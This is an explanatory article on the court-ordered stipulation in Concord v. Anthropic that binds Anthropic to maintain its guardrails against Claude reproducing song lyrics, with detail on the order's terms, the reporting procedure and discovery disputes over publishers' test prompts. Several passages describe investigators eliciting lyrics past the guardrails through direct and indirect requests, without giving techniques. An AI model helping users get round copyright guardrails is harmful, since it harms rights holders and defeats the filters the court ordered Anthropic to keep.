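# The January 2025 Guardrail Agreement on Song Lyrics in Concord v. Anthropic

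## The lawsuit and the injunction the publishers asked for

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit about song lyrics in US federal court. Eight music publishers filed it in October 2023 against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the AI model Claude. They object to Anthropic training Claude on their lyrics and to Claude reproducing those lyrics in its answers to users. On 30 December 2024, the two sides signed a stipulation about Claude's answers. A stipulation is a written agreement between the parties to a lawsuit, and it becomes a court order once the judge signs it. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails, which it says are meant to prevent outputs that infringe copyright. Judge Eumi K. Lee of the Northern District of California signed the stipulation on 2 January 2025, and the rest of the lawsuit continued.

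### The parties and their claims

A music publisher controls rights in compositions, including their lyrics, and earns money by licensing them. The eight plaintiffs belong to three groups. Concord, based in Nashville, holds rights in more than 800,000 works. Six plaintiffs belong to Universal Music Publishing Group, one of the biggest music publishers. ABKCO, an independent publisher in New York, holds rights in songs by Sam Cooke and by Mick Jagger and Keith Richards.

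The publishers sued in the federal court in Nashville on 18 October 2023. In Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), they alleged that Anthropic had collected huge amounts of text from the internet, including their lyrics, and copied it without permission to train Claude. They attached a list of 500 songs, the works in suit, as a sample of the millions in their catalogues. They alleged that Claude would give all or much of the lyrics to "Gimme Shelter", "American Pie" or "Halo" to a user who asked for them. They also alleged that Claude produced their lyrics unasked, for instance when a user wanted a new song on some topic or a short story in the style of a particular songwriter. Anthropic paid nothing for the right to show these lyrics, unlike licensed lyrics websites.

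The publishers claim that copying lyrics to train Claude infringes copyright, and that Claude's answers infringe it too. If the training did infringe, that infringement was complete before any user typed a question. The claim about outputs also raises the issue of who made the copy. Direct infringement is copying by the defendant itself, while secondary infringement is liability for copying by others, such as users. The publishers pleaded both forms of secondary infringement: contributory, which rests on helping or encouraging the copying, and vicarious, which rests on profiting from copying that one could have controlled. They also accused Anthropic of removing copyright management information, such as songwriters' names. *Anthropic Wins Transfer to California in AI Copyright Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, links direct infringement to training and secondary infringement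 to outputs, but the publishers' complaint alleged direct infringement through both.

Even a guardrail that kept every lyric out of the model's outputs would not resolve the training claim, because the copying would already have happened. Anthropic's main defence to that claim is fair use, which allows some copying without permission under US copyright law. Courts judge fair use by four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Anthropic argues that it broke lyrics into fragments to teach a model how language works, and that this purpose is very different from a song's. The publishers respond that Anthropic copied entire works for profit and threatens a growing market in licences for training material.

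In defending its training as fair use, Anthropic described Claude as "not technologically capable of outputting the texts of those songs going forward". Working guardrails were therefore useful to Anthropic in answering the training claim as well as the output claim.

### The first motion, in Tennessee

Copyright cases can take years, so a plaintiff can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that makes a party do or stop something while the case is undecided. The plaintiff has to show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that money cannot compensate for, which is difficult to prove for companies that sell lyric licences every day at known prices.

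The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction on 16 November 2023. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023), they asked the court to make Anthropic "implement effective guardrails in its currently available AI models", so that Claude would not reproduce their lyrics, and to forbid Anthropic to copy their lyrics to train future models. Both requests covered all of the publishers' lyrics, with the 500 listed songs as examples. In the supporting memorandum, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Concord and ABKCO ask court for injunction to stop Anthropic AI*, they wrote that Claude had returned verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics when prompted for each of the 500.

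Anthropic (2024) filed its opposition on 16 January 2024. Its main argument on outputs was that the request was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide. It said that it had always had guardrails, that any lyrics that got past them were a "bug", and that it had added more guardrails since the complaint. It thought it unlikely that any user could now extract a material portion of the listed songs. Anthropic also said it had told the publishers before they filed the motion that this work was under way, and had offered to cover everything they claimed to own. They replied that their catalogue was "constantly being updated" and pointed to a public list of titles without lyrics.

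In the rest of its argument on outputs, Anthropic said that the publishers and their agents had made the copies themselves by typing the prompts, and that they had no evidence anyone else had received their lyrics. It argued that money could make up for any lost licence fees. It also said that the publishers had been getting lyrics out of Claude since June 2023 but did not complain for about four months, which undercut their claim of urgency. Finally, it argued that an order covering millions of unlisted songs would reach far beyond the case.

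The early evidence on outputs was thin on both sides. The publishers' expert, Ben Zhao, included an exchange in which Claude refused to give the lyrics of "I Will Survive", and he conceded that consistent results were unlikely. That is compatible with the publishers' statement about the 500 songs, since a prompt can fail several times and then succeed, but it is weak evidence of what ordinary users were getting. Anthropic replied in its brief with a general statement that typical users do not ask Claude for existing lyrics.

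Anthropic noted that roughly two dozen other lawsuits raised the same issue about training and that no plaintiff in those cases had sought a preliminary injunction. It wanted the court to wait for a full record, either at trial or at summary judgment, where a judge rules without a trial on points whose material facts are undisputed.

The Tennessee court never ruled on any of this. Anthropic had also argued that the publishers had sued in the wrong place, partly because they had accepted its terms of service, which send disputes to San Francisco, when they opened accounts. The publishers called it "plainly wrong" that Anthropic should answer only in its "Silicon Valley backyard", Complete Music Update (2024) reported. While they waited, they filed a motion asking about the status of their injunction request, according to Justia's docket, *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*.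 On 24 June 2024, more than seven months after the request, Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw held that his court had no personal jurisdiction over Anthropic, meaning it had no power to bind the company in this case. He declined to dismiss the case and transferred it to the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins California Transfer for Lyrics Copyright Lawsuit* (2024).

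### From "implement" to "maintain"

The publishers renewed their motion in California on 1 August 2024. MLex's *Music publishers seek injunction in US case against Anthropic* (2024) quotes their argument that if the court waited for the end of the lawsuit, "then the damage will be done". The publishers still wanted to keep their lyrics out of the training of future models, but their request about outputs had changed. They now asked that Anthropic "maintain its already-implemented guardrails", as quoted in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025).

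Later accounts do not make this change clear. A client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), attributes the "maintain" wording to the 2023 motion, where it does not appear. *What Anthropic's deal with music publishers does and doesn't do* (Barcott, 2025) quotes the 2023 motion correctly but then moves directly to the agreement, and infers that Anthropic had "apparently convinced" the publishers that its guardrails were sufficient. The August 2024 motion suggests otherwise, since in the passages Quinn Emanuel quotes from it, the publishers "seek simply to maintain" the guardrails while remarking that these "appear far from perfect".

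A better explanation is that the publishers had found a request that Anthropic could hardly refuse. Anthropic had already told the Tennessee court that the new guardrails would "remain in place indefinitely". An order to implement *effective* guardrails would have needed a standard for how many lines of a song count as a failure, after how many attempts, and for which of several million songs. The parties would have fought over each of these, and the judge would have had to tell a company what to build. An order to *maintain* guardrails only needs the existing system as its baseline. Anthropic gave up little by promising to continue what it said it was already doing. The publishers still benefited, because a company can drop a voluntary measure when it likes, but not one that a court has ordered it to keep. The drawback for them was that the baseline was now Anthropic's own system, which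 they had just called imperfect.

Anthropic used the new wording against the publishers in its opposition that August. Complete Music Update's *Using lyrics without permission has not caused any “irreparable harm” to music* (2024) describes its argument that they had "effectively conceded" that the added guardrails worked, and so could show no continuing harm from outputs. That inference is too strong, because one can want to keep an imperfect safeguard when having none would be worse. Still, the argument had some force. If the publishers were content with the guardrails as they stood, the harm they feared from outputs lay mostly in what Anthropic might do later, which is harder to present as imminent. Anthropic also complained again about delay, now saying that the publishers had been silent for five months before suing, and blamed the time lost in Tennessee on their "litigation gamesmanship".

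Trade groups for record companies, music publishers, newspapers and book publishers took the publishers' side in early August. RIAA's *Brief of the Recording Industry Association of America, National Music Publishers’ Association* (2024) mainly argued about licensing, saying that competitors pay for the works they use and that Anthropic could do the same. That argument bears far more on training than on guardrails. Law360's *Parties To Music Publishers’ AI Suit Brief Injunction, Motion To Dismiss* (2024) reported that by September the publishers were calling their proposed injunction narrow, and Anthropic was saying that they had no evidence of its newest models reproducing lyrics.

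### The hearing and the signing

Judge Lee took over the case on 21 August 2024 and heard argument on the motion on 25 November. The fullest public account is *Judge Lee holds marathon hearing re* (2024), published the next day on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. It gives the impressions of a blogger who sat through nearly four hours of argument without having read the briefs. Judge Lee spent the first 90 minutes on the scope of the injunction. She said she hoped the parties could stipulate to keeping the current guardrails in place, so that she would not have to issue an order.

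The parties were already close to an agreement. The publishers accepted the current guardrails but disliked a clause in the draft that let Anthropic "modify" them for updated versions of Claude, because they feared it would allow "degradation". Anthropic's lawyers replied that the draft did not contain the word "degradation" and that future versions would also have guardrails against lyrics. Judge Lee suggested deleting "modify" and mentioning the "effectiveness" of the guardrails in new versions, then left the parties to discuss it after the hearing. The publishers had dropped effectiveness from their request in August, but it now came back as a limit on future changes.

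She had other doubts about the motion, which gave the publishers good reason to settle what they could. She was concerned that they might be seeking a mandatory injunction, which compels a party to act rather than preserving the status quo, and which courts are much more reluctant to grant. She thought money might be an adequate remedy. She also wanted to know whether the order would cover hundreds of thousands of songs or millions, how anyone would enforce a standard of effectiveness, and whether it would extend to other companies' products that run on Claude. Anthropic had less to fear from a ruling, but a stipulation spared it the risk of an order whose wording it had not agreed to.

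It is a little uncertain how hard the judge pushed for an agreement. The day after the hearing, the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World described her as "hoping" for one. Its later post, *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”*, said she had "strongly recommended" one.

The parties were not close to a similar compromise on training. Judge Lee regarded fair use in AI training as a novel question, and the publishers' request about future models remained pending until she denied it in March 2025. On 19 December 2024 she held a separate hearing on Anthropic's motion to dismiss some of the other claims. On 30 December, Matthew Oppenheim signed the guardrail agreement for the publishers and Joseph Wetzel signed it for Anthropic. The parties agreed that the court should treat the publishers' request to maintain the guardrails as denied as moot, which means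 refused because nothing is left to decide, without a ruling on who was right. They filed the agreement the same day, and *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* (Levy, 2024) reported it that evening.

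## What the agreement says and what each side said about it

Judge Lee signed the agreement, which is public as Document 291 in the case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025). The title still includes "Proposed" because the judge signed the same document the lawyers had drafted. The agreement has nine numbered paragraphs and is about two and a half pages long. The first four paragraphs cover the history of the case and the court's jurisdiction over copyright claims. Anthropic's promises are all in paragraph 6.

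### What Anthropic promised

The parties defined the guardrails in paragraph 5 as measures by which Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs of copyrighted content". The publishers therefore agreed that Anthropic had some measures in place, but not that the measures worked, or even that their real purpose was to prevent infringement. Entertainment Law & Finance (2025) quoted the definition only from "prevent" onwards, omitting "asserts that it seeks to", which makes the guardrails sound proven.

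The definition covers copyrighted content in general, "including Publishers' works", not just the 500 listed songs. However, Anthropic wrote in its January 2024 brief that it had built the additional safeguards to prevent display of the works in suit. If some of those safeguards recognised only the listed songs, keeping them in place would not protect the rest of the publishers' catalogues.

Paragraph 6(a) requires Anthropic to "maintain its already implemented Guardrails" in its current models and products. This most naturally refers to the guardrails as they stood at the signing. Anthropic could therefore probably withdraw a filter improvement it made in 2025 without breaking this promise, as long as the system stayed as good as it was at the end of 2024.

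The parties did not answer Judge Lee's question about other companies' products that run on Claude. They wrote only about Anthropic's own models and products, so the answer may depend on whether a guardrail is part of the model. Anthropic had told the Tennessee court that the barriers it added after the lawsuit began were "a part of the model". If so, they would also be present in customers' products, while a filter that ran only in Anthropic's own chat application would not.

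Anthropic must apply guardrails to text input and output for large language models and products it introduces later, "in a manner consistent with" the existing guardrails. "Input" most naturally means what a user types, such as a request for the words of a song. It does not mean the text used for training, which paragraph 8 covers separately. The parties did not require the new guardrails to be identical to the old ones, which would make little sense for a different model, or expressly require them to perform as well.

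Anthropic may also expand, improve, optimise or change the way it implements the guardrails, as long as the changes do not "materially diminish" their efficacy. This wording resolved the disagreement at the hearing over the word "modify". The agreement drops that word, and Anthropic can still change the implementation, but the publishers got a limit based on how well the guardrails work. The word "materially" allows small losses, and the parties did not address a series of small losses that add up to a large one.

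The promise about new models sets a vaguer standard than the limit on changes. If a new model can recite more lyrics from memory than the one before it, the same filters might let more lyrics through, even though Anthropic has not changed the guardrails. The publishers would then have to argue that the new model's guardrails were not "consistent" with the earlier ones, rather than that a change had diminished their efficacy.

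### What is missing from the text

The agreement does not describe the guardrails. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) wrote that their content "remains redacted", in a blog post that is dated October 2024 but discusses the signed order. Document 291 has no redactions, but the public copy of Anthropic's January 2024 brief omits passages about the newer measures. The remaining text describes them in general terms, as limits on what the model can output, training to recognise and avoid answers that might infringe, and "other approaches". For details, the brief refers to a declaration by Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders.

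Barcott, who works for a non-profit that campaigns for transparency in AI, complained that the guardrails "remain a mystery to the rest of us", which prevents outsiders from scrutinising them. Some secrecy may be justified, because people who know how a filter works can get round it more easily. But the parties did not refer to a confidential description either. A dispute about what Anthropic had "already implemented" could therefore begin with an argument about which guardrails existed in December 2024, when Kaplan's declaration was almost a year old.

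The parties also did not set a numerical standard, such as a maximum number of consecutive words from a song or a failure rate over a set of test prompts. Anthropic did not promise that lyrics would never appear. It had told the Tennessee court that its measures were "generally quite effective" but "not perfect", and that shorter texts might get past them, particularly if a user set out to misuse Claude. A single chorus in Claude's output is therefore not in itself a breach of paragraph 6(a), although the publishers can report it under a separate procedure in paragraph 6(b).

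Some press coverage overstated what Anthropic had agreed to. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Agrees to Stop Claude Chatbot's Ability to Spit Out Lyrics* reported that the company would "put a stop to" showing users the publishers' lyrics and would "better maintain" its guardrails. Anthropic had agreed to maintain them, not improve them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude chatbot can no longer quote your favorite songs* reported that Claude was also no longer allowed to create new lyrics based on protected material. The agreement mentions derivative works only among the things the publishers may report.

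The agreement involved no payment and did not change Anthropic's exposure to damages. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved 'guardrails' in Anthropic AI dispute* noted that the publishers were seeking $150,000 per infringement, which would come to $75 million for 500 songs.

Paragraph 6(a) sets no end date for the duty to maintain the guardrails, whereas the publishers may report failures "during the pendency of this proceeding". The publishers could argue that this difference is deliberate and that the duty outlasts the lawsuit. The stronger reading is probably that the duty ends with the case, because the parties were resolving a motion for a *preliminary* injunction, which would have lasted only until the final judgment.

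### Enforcement and reservations

In paragraph 6(c), Anthropic agreed to submit to the court's jurisdiction in any dispute over the agreement. Anthropic had earlier avoided litigating in Tennessee by contesting the court's jurisdiction there, so the publishers had reason to want this in writing. The parties also gave the court authority to enforce the agreement "by all lawful and appropriate means", without listing them. A judge who found a breach could order Anthropic to restore a guardrail. If Anthropic disobeyed the order, the court could hold it in contempt and impose fines that grow until it complied.

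Contempt normally requires a clear command and strong proof that the party disobeyed it. If Anthropic switched off its filters, the publishers would have a good case. Their case would be much weaker if Anthropic released a new model with guardrails that it called consistent but the publishers called worse. Breaching the agreement is also different from infringing copyright, because Anthropic could weaken a filter without any lyrics getting out, and lyrics could get past filters that had not been weakened.

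Under paragraph 7, the guardrail request would be denied as moot only if the judge entered the agreement as an order. Anthropic had long argued that the request was moot, and the publishers accepted this, but only once a court order had replaced Anthropic's voluntary commitment. The denial ended the request for temporary protection, but the claim that Claude's outputs infringe copyright remained in the lawsuit. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) notes that Judge Lee later regarded the agreement as resolving the part of the motion that concerned Claude's output.

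In paragraph 8, both sides kept their rights and defences on everything else. They specifically mentioned the publishers' request that Anthropic stop using unauthorised copies of their lyrics to train future models, which both sides "continue to dispute". They also agreed that nobody should treat the agreement, or anything a party did or said in connection with it, as an admission of liability, fault or wrongdoing.

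Under paragraph 9, the document is the parties' entire understanding on its subject and replaces all earlier negotiations and agreements, written or oral. This makes it hard for the publishers to hold Anthropic to its earlier offer to build guardrails for everything they claimed to own, or to its lawyers' assurances at the hearing about future versions of Claude. It also makes it hard for Anthropic to rely on the draft that let it "modify" the guardrails. A court would still have to look outside the document to learn what the guardrails were, because the document does not describe them.

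### Settlement, injunction or something else

A stipulation becomes an order when the judge orders what the parties have agreed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Packet* (2024), a template that people without lawyers can use, has a space for the agreement, followed by a page for the judge's order. In Document 291, the judge's part is a single line above Judge Lee's signature that reads "Pursuant to stipulation, it is so ordered." Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee grants order by stipulation re* therefore correctly calls it an "order by stipulation".

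Several outlets called the agreement a settlement, but settling a claim means giving it up, usually in return for something, and the publishers gave up none of theirs. Meyer (2025), in *Anthropic settles with Universal and other music publishers over Claude's lyrical training*, wrote that Anthropic had "settled some of the claims". The headline is even less accurate, because the parties recorded that they still disagreed about training. Barcott also used the word "settlement", but warned readers not to be fooled by it and called the deal a "temporary truce". The word is also misleading about enforcement. If a company breaks an ordinary private settlement, the other side may have to sue for breach of contract, but this agreement is a court order, so the publishers can go directly back to the judge who issued it.

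Legal news services preferred the word "injunction". Scharf (2025), in *Anthropic Will Guard Against Lyric Infringement During Suit*, called it a "partial injunction", as did Pillsbury. Law360's *Music Publishers, Anthropic Agree To Lyric Output Injunction* (2025) reported that the judge had granted a "stipulated preliminary injunction". The term is formally wrong because Judge Lee denied the request for an injunction on this point. She did not find that the publishers were likely to win or that they faced irreparable harm. The usual words of command are also missing, such as "restrained and enjoined", which the judge applied to government agencies in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* in a 2026 case that Anthropic brought against the US Department of War. Federal procedural rules also require an injunction to describe in reasonable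 detail what a party must do, without referring the reader to another document. An order to maintain undescribed guardrails would have had trouble meeting that requirement.

In practice, though, "partial injunction" is close to accurate, and describes the agreement better than "settlement" does. A court order requires Anthropic to keep its filters on while the lawsuit continues, and Anthropic risks contempt if it switches them off.

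Some reports also credited Judge Lee with words or findings that were not hers. Music Business Worldwide attributed to her a sentence from paragraph 6(b) that the parties' lawyers had drafted. Ars Technica's *Anthropic gives court authority to intervene if chatbot spits out song lyrics* said that, in her view, the question of whether the guardrails were strong enough was now settled. She added only her signature and the date to the agreement, and neither she nor the parties had decided that question.

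### The statements of January 2025

Both sides commented on Friday 3 January, the day after the signing, according to PYMNTS's summary of a Reuters report. In a statement on behalf of the publishers, printed by Music Business Worldwide, Universal Music Group welcomed the court's approval of the guardrails as "effectively acknowledging the merits of our claims against Claude's infringing outputs". It is unclear from the sentence whether the court or Anthropic is meant to have acknowledged the merits, but the text of the agreement supports neither reading. Judge Lee did not rule on any claim, and the two sides had agreed in paragraph 8 that the deal was not an admission.

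A company might accept court supervision of its guardrails because it sees legal risk in its outputs, or because it expects to keep the guardrails anyway and would rather not argue about them in court. The publishers nevertheless made their claim stronger over time. By March 2025, they were saying that Anthropic "had already conceded the merits" of the output claims, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*.

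The rest of Universal's January statement followed the agreement more closely. Universal said that Anthropic would have to maintain its guardrails and implement them in future models, and that the request about training was still pending. It called the agreement "a positive step forward".

Anthropic said that Claude "isn't designed to be used for copyright infringement" and that the company had "numerous processes in place" to prevent it. It called its decision to sign "consistent with those priorities". The statement fits paragraph 6(a) but plays down the court's new power to enforce the promise.

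Anthropic added that it looked forward to showing that training AI on potentially copyrighted material is "a quintessential fair use". The parties did not mention fair use in the agreement, and in paragraph 8 they left the dispute over training unresolved.

### Disagreement over who gained

Quinn Emanuel called the order "an interim victory for the Publishers". Meyer wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "do what it's already doing", with the reporting procedure as the one potentially significant change. His summary leaves out enforcement. Quinn Emanuel's description is fair for this part of the motion, because the publishers got the promise they had asked for, in a form that a court can enforce, without having to prove irreparable harm.

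Luiza Jarovsky, a commentator on AI governance whom Barcott quotes, thought Anthropic had won strategically. In her view, its lawyers had drawn the judge's attention towards outputs and away from training, for which the company had neither asked the publishers' consent nor paid them. She also thought they had obtained "a legal acknowledgment" that the guardrails might be effective. Her second point has the same flaw as Universal's statement, because the publishers acknowledged only that Anthropic "asserts" a purpose for its guardrails.

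Barcott disagreed "slightly" with her first point, because the publishers had expressly kept their objection to training. That is correct as a matter of legal rights, but it does not fully answer her, because Claude reciting a famous song is much easier to present as harm than the same song's use among trillions of fragments of training text. Once the parties had resolved the request about outputs, the publishers had to justify the rest of their injunction by the harm from training alone. Judge Lee held them to this in March 2025. *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (Sookman, 2025) quotes her observation that the reputational harm they described seemed to come largely from Claude's outputs, which the agreement had already dealt with.

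## Reporting a failure and judging whether the guardrails work

### The reporting procedure

Paragraph 6(b) of Concord Music Group and Anthropic's stipulation lets the publishers complain directly to Anthropic if they find their lyrics in Claude's output. They start the procedure by sending a written notice that the guardrails "are not effectively preventing" such output, which they may do at any time while the lawsuit is pending. Only the publishers can use the procedure, not a songwriter with another company or a user who notices lyrics in an answer.

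A notice may cover any composition that the publishers own or control, not just the 499 works in the lawsuit. It may cover lyrics reproduced "in whole or in part", so a single verse is enough. It may also cover derivative works, such as a rewritten song that keeps much of the original. The parties did not say what evidence a notice must contain. The publishers could report a single output, although one output is weak support for a claim that the guardrails are not working "effectively".

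Anthropic must respond "expeditiously" and investigate, but the parties set no specific deadline. The publishers must cooperate in good faith, which presumably means telling Anthropic which prompts they used and when. Anthropic would have trouble reproducing a failure without the prompt, and might even with it, because Claude can give different answers to the same prompt.

Anthropic must eventually give a detailed written answer explaining when and how it will address the problem, or clearly state that it will not. It can therefore refuse without giving reasons, but ignoring a notice would breach the agreement.

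The publishers kept the right to seek the court's intervention "on an expedited basis" at any stage, even before the investigation finishes. But if Anthropic had investigated and answered, the judge would have nothing to enforce under 6(b), and the publishers would have to show that Anthropic had broken its promise in 6(a) to maintain the guardrails.

No notice or request for enforcement appears to be public. Law360's case page lists its stories up to January 2026, and no headline concerns a notice or a breach. In August 2026, Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* included the agreement in a history of the case but mentioned no later dispute about it. Notices are private letters, so the publishers may have sent some that Anthropic dealt with quietly. They may also prefer to raise any failures in the lawsuit, where an infringing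 output can support a claim for damages.

### An invented example

Suppose the publishers send the same 500 requests for lyrics to two versions of Claude. (These numbers are invented.) The older model, which was already on the market when the parties signed, returns lyrics 5 times, the same as it would have then. A newer model returns them 40 times, so the failure rate has risen from 1% to 8%.

The publishers can report all 45 outputs under 6(b), including the five from the older model. Those five do not show a breach of 6(a), because Anthropic promised to keep the guardrails it had, and those guardrails already let some lyrics through.

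Whether the 40 outputs show a breach depends on why the number rose. If Anthropic released the newer model without any guardrails on lyrics, it broke its promise. If it loosened a filter, the publishers could argue that it had "materially" diminished the efficacy of the guardrails. The case is hardest if Anthropic kept the same filters and the newer model has memorized more songs, because the publishers could then point only to the worse result.

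Even if Anthropic had loosened a filter, the parties could dispute whether the loss was material, because the agreement sets no threshold. The publishers would say that failures had increased eightfold. Anthropic would say that the guardrails used to stop 99% of the requests and now stop 92%, a drop of seven percentage points. The publishers' figure seems more informative, since guardrails are meant to prevent failures, but the judge could prefer either.

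The judge would also have to look at how the publishers got the numbers. A rise from 5 to 40 failures in 500 requests is very unlikely to be due to chance, though a rise from 5 to 8 easily could be. If 30 of the 40 answers quoted only one line, the parties would argue about whether those were failures. If the publishers had chosen requests they expected to produce lyrics, the failure rate would be higher than the one ordinary users see. The publishers would also need the older model, with its original guardrails, for comparison. If Anthropic had withdrawn it, they would have to rely on old records.

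### How the guardrails operate

The most detailed public description of the guardrails is Anthropic's *Declaration of Jared Kaplan* (Kaplan, 2024), which covers both "pre-existing and new" ones. Kaplan signed it in August 2024, and Anthropic refiled a redacted version on 23 December, a week before the parties signed the agreement. This declaration is therefore a better guide to the agreement's baseline than the one he gave in the Tennessee proceedings.

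Kaplan explained that Anthropic first trains Claude on a huge amount of text and then trains it further to follow a set of written principles, which the company calls a constitution. One principle is against copyright infringement. Anthropic does some of this training "specifically to prevent the regurgitation of copyrighted material", so that the model itself learns to refuse. When a user asked for the words or chords of Ariana Grande's "7 Rings", Claude declined because of "copyright concerns".

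Anthropic had also built filters to stop Claude from reproducing the 500 songs on the publishers' list. Kaplan said Anthropic meant its improvements to protect copyrighted works in general, including the publishers', but he mentioned specific filters only for the listed songs.

Some of the guardrails probably use classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories instead of writing it. Kaplan defined the term in a footnote and gave the example of sorting harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the sentence it annotates is redacted. Redactions cover most of his thirteen paragraphs on the guardrails, including nearly everything about how the newer ones work.

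Anthropic also tries to remove duplicate texts from its training data, because a model is more likely to memorise a text that occurs there many times. This should reduce memorisation of lyrics, which appear on many websites, but Kaplan acknowledged that the process misses some duplicates.

According to Loeb & Loeb, the publishers allege that the guardrails analyse both users' prompts and Claude's answers, and alert Anthropic when Claude produces copyrighted lyrics. That fits the agreement's reference to guardrails on "text input and output", although Judge Lee has only found the allegation plausible enough for the case to continue.

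In its *Defendant's Reply in Support of Motion for Clarification of Protective Order* (2025), Anthropic complained that the publishers' lawyers had used confidential information from a lawsuit by book authors to ask about LibGen, a pirate library, and its use in the guardrails. Anthropic called this use of LibGen "alleged" and, a few lines later, "a fact that had not been publicly disclosed". The details are confidential, but one possible reason to use a library of books is that a filter that recognises protected text may need copies to compare against.

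### The publishers' tests

In March 2026, the publishers asked Judge Lee for summary judgment on direct infringement and fair use. They wrote in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that Claude had given them verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics for each of the 499 works when asked directly, and that they had also obtained lyrics through dozens of indirect requests and requests for derivative works. Their linguistics expert, Robert Leonard, compared the outputs with the original lyrics and found they overlapped almost word for word.

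This is good evidence that Claude could reproduce the songs, but it does not show how well the guardrails worked after the agreement. The publishers gave no dates or model versions in that passage, and they had already made nearly the same claim about all 500 songs in November 2023. Some or all of the results may come from models and guardrails that Anthropic has since replaced.

The publishers also have evidence from after the lawsuit began. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026), the publishers planned to call witnesses who had obtained lyrics despite the guardrails, using prompts that "anyone could do". Judging that evidence requires knowing how often the same people tried and failed. The two sides argued for much of 2025 about whether Anthropic was entitled to that information.

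### The dispute over failed prompts

The publishers gave Anthropic about 4,659 records of prompts and answers, which they said were all the ones they had relied on. Anthropic asked for the others too. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied that request in her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions*. She treated the undisclosed prompts as attorney work product, which is material prepared for a lawsuit that the other side normally cannot see. A lawyer's choice of prompts can reveal how the lawyer is thinking about the case. She left Anthropic free to make a narrower request later.

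By October, the publishers had made clear they would use their own tests to argue that the guardrails were ineffective. Van Keulen ruled that Anthropic was therefore entitled to evidence of how often the guardrails "did not fail", as quoted in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). She ordered the publishers to disclose how many prompts they had used, including how many had produced lyrics and how many had not.

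The parties then disagreed over about 15,000 other records, which Anthropic had found by searching Claude's traffic for the titles and lyrics of the works in the lawsuit. The publishers objected that counts from these records could mislead because a targeted search does not produce a random sample. Anthropic replied that the publishers could explain this at trial. Van Keulen ordered the publishers to disclose the counts but did not let Anthropic ask about them in depositions, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025) reported.

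Anthropic still wanted the prompts themselves. At a hearing on 16 December, the publishers called this an overbroad third attempt to get protected material, according to *Anthropic Seeks Music Publishers' Claude IP Testing Data* (Atkins, 2025). Two days later, van Keulen granted part of the request, ordering the publishers to produce all the prompts and answers, successful or not, from tests that their investigators and client witnesses had run after the lawsuit began. She reasoned that if a witness testified that the guardrails had failed, Anthropic had to be able to ask how the witness got that result and whether ordinary users would type the same prompts.

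The prompts from before the lawsuit stayed private because the publishers said they would use those tests mainly to show that lyrics were easy to obtain and that Anthropic had infringed wilfully. But the publishers had to give more detailed counts for both periods and for their own prompts in a large sample of Claude's traffic. The counts separate clear successes from disputed results, such as allegedly "hallucinated" lyrics, and from refusals and other non-infringing answers. eDiscovery Today quotes van Keulen comparing the publishers' successes to a "numerator" and saying that fairness required them to give Anthropic the "denominator" too, meaning the total number of attempts.

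eDiscovery Today's summary says that the order excluded attorney prompts, which is too broad. The passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) expressly includes prompts that attorneys drafted and then gave to investigators or client witnesses. The exclusion probably covers prompts that the lawyers ran themselves.

Van Keulen's reasoning is persuasive. Getting lyrics for 499 songs in 600 attempts would suggest that the guardrails barely worked, while needing 600,000 attempts would suggest that they nearly always worked. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Should Anthropic get discovery of Concord Music's investigatory prompts and outputs* (2025) adds that an investigator's extraordinary efforts may reveal little about normal use. Even if the failure rate was low, though, the investigators still obtained outputs containing lyrics.

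This dispute may also help explain why no notice under 6(b) has become public. Cooperating with Anthropic's investigation would probably have meant handing over the kind of information the publishers were fighting to protect.

### Anthropic's evidence and the court's sample

In September 2026, Anthropic cited an expert analysis that called its current guardrails "extremely effective", according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks AI copyright cases. The summary gives no method or failure rate, so readers can't use it to check that description. The analysis also concerns the 2026 guardrails, and judging whether Anthropic had kept its promise would require comparing them with those of December 2024.

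Kaplan had made a weaker argument in August 2024. He said he understood that the publishers had not pointed to any infringing outputs since they filed their first injunction papers and Anthropic added its newer guardrails. That could mean the guardrails worked, or that the publishers had not tested them much or had not disclosed the results.

A random sample of Claude's traffic would reveal more about ordinary use than tests by either side. In March 2025, Van Keulen (2025) ordered Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample of prompts and answers from before and after the lawsuit began. She barred the company from later arguing that the sample did not represent the six months it came from.

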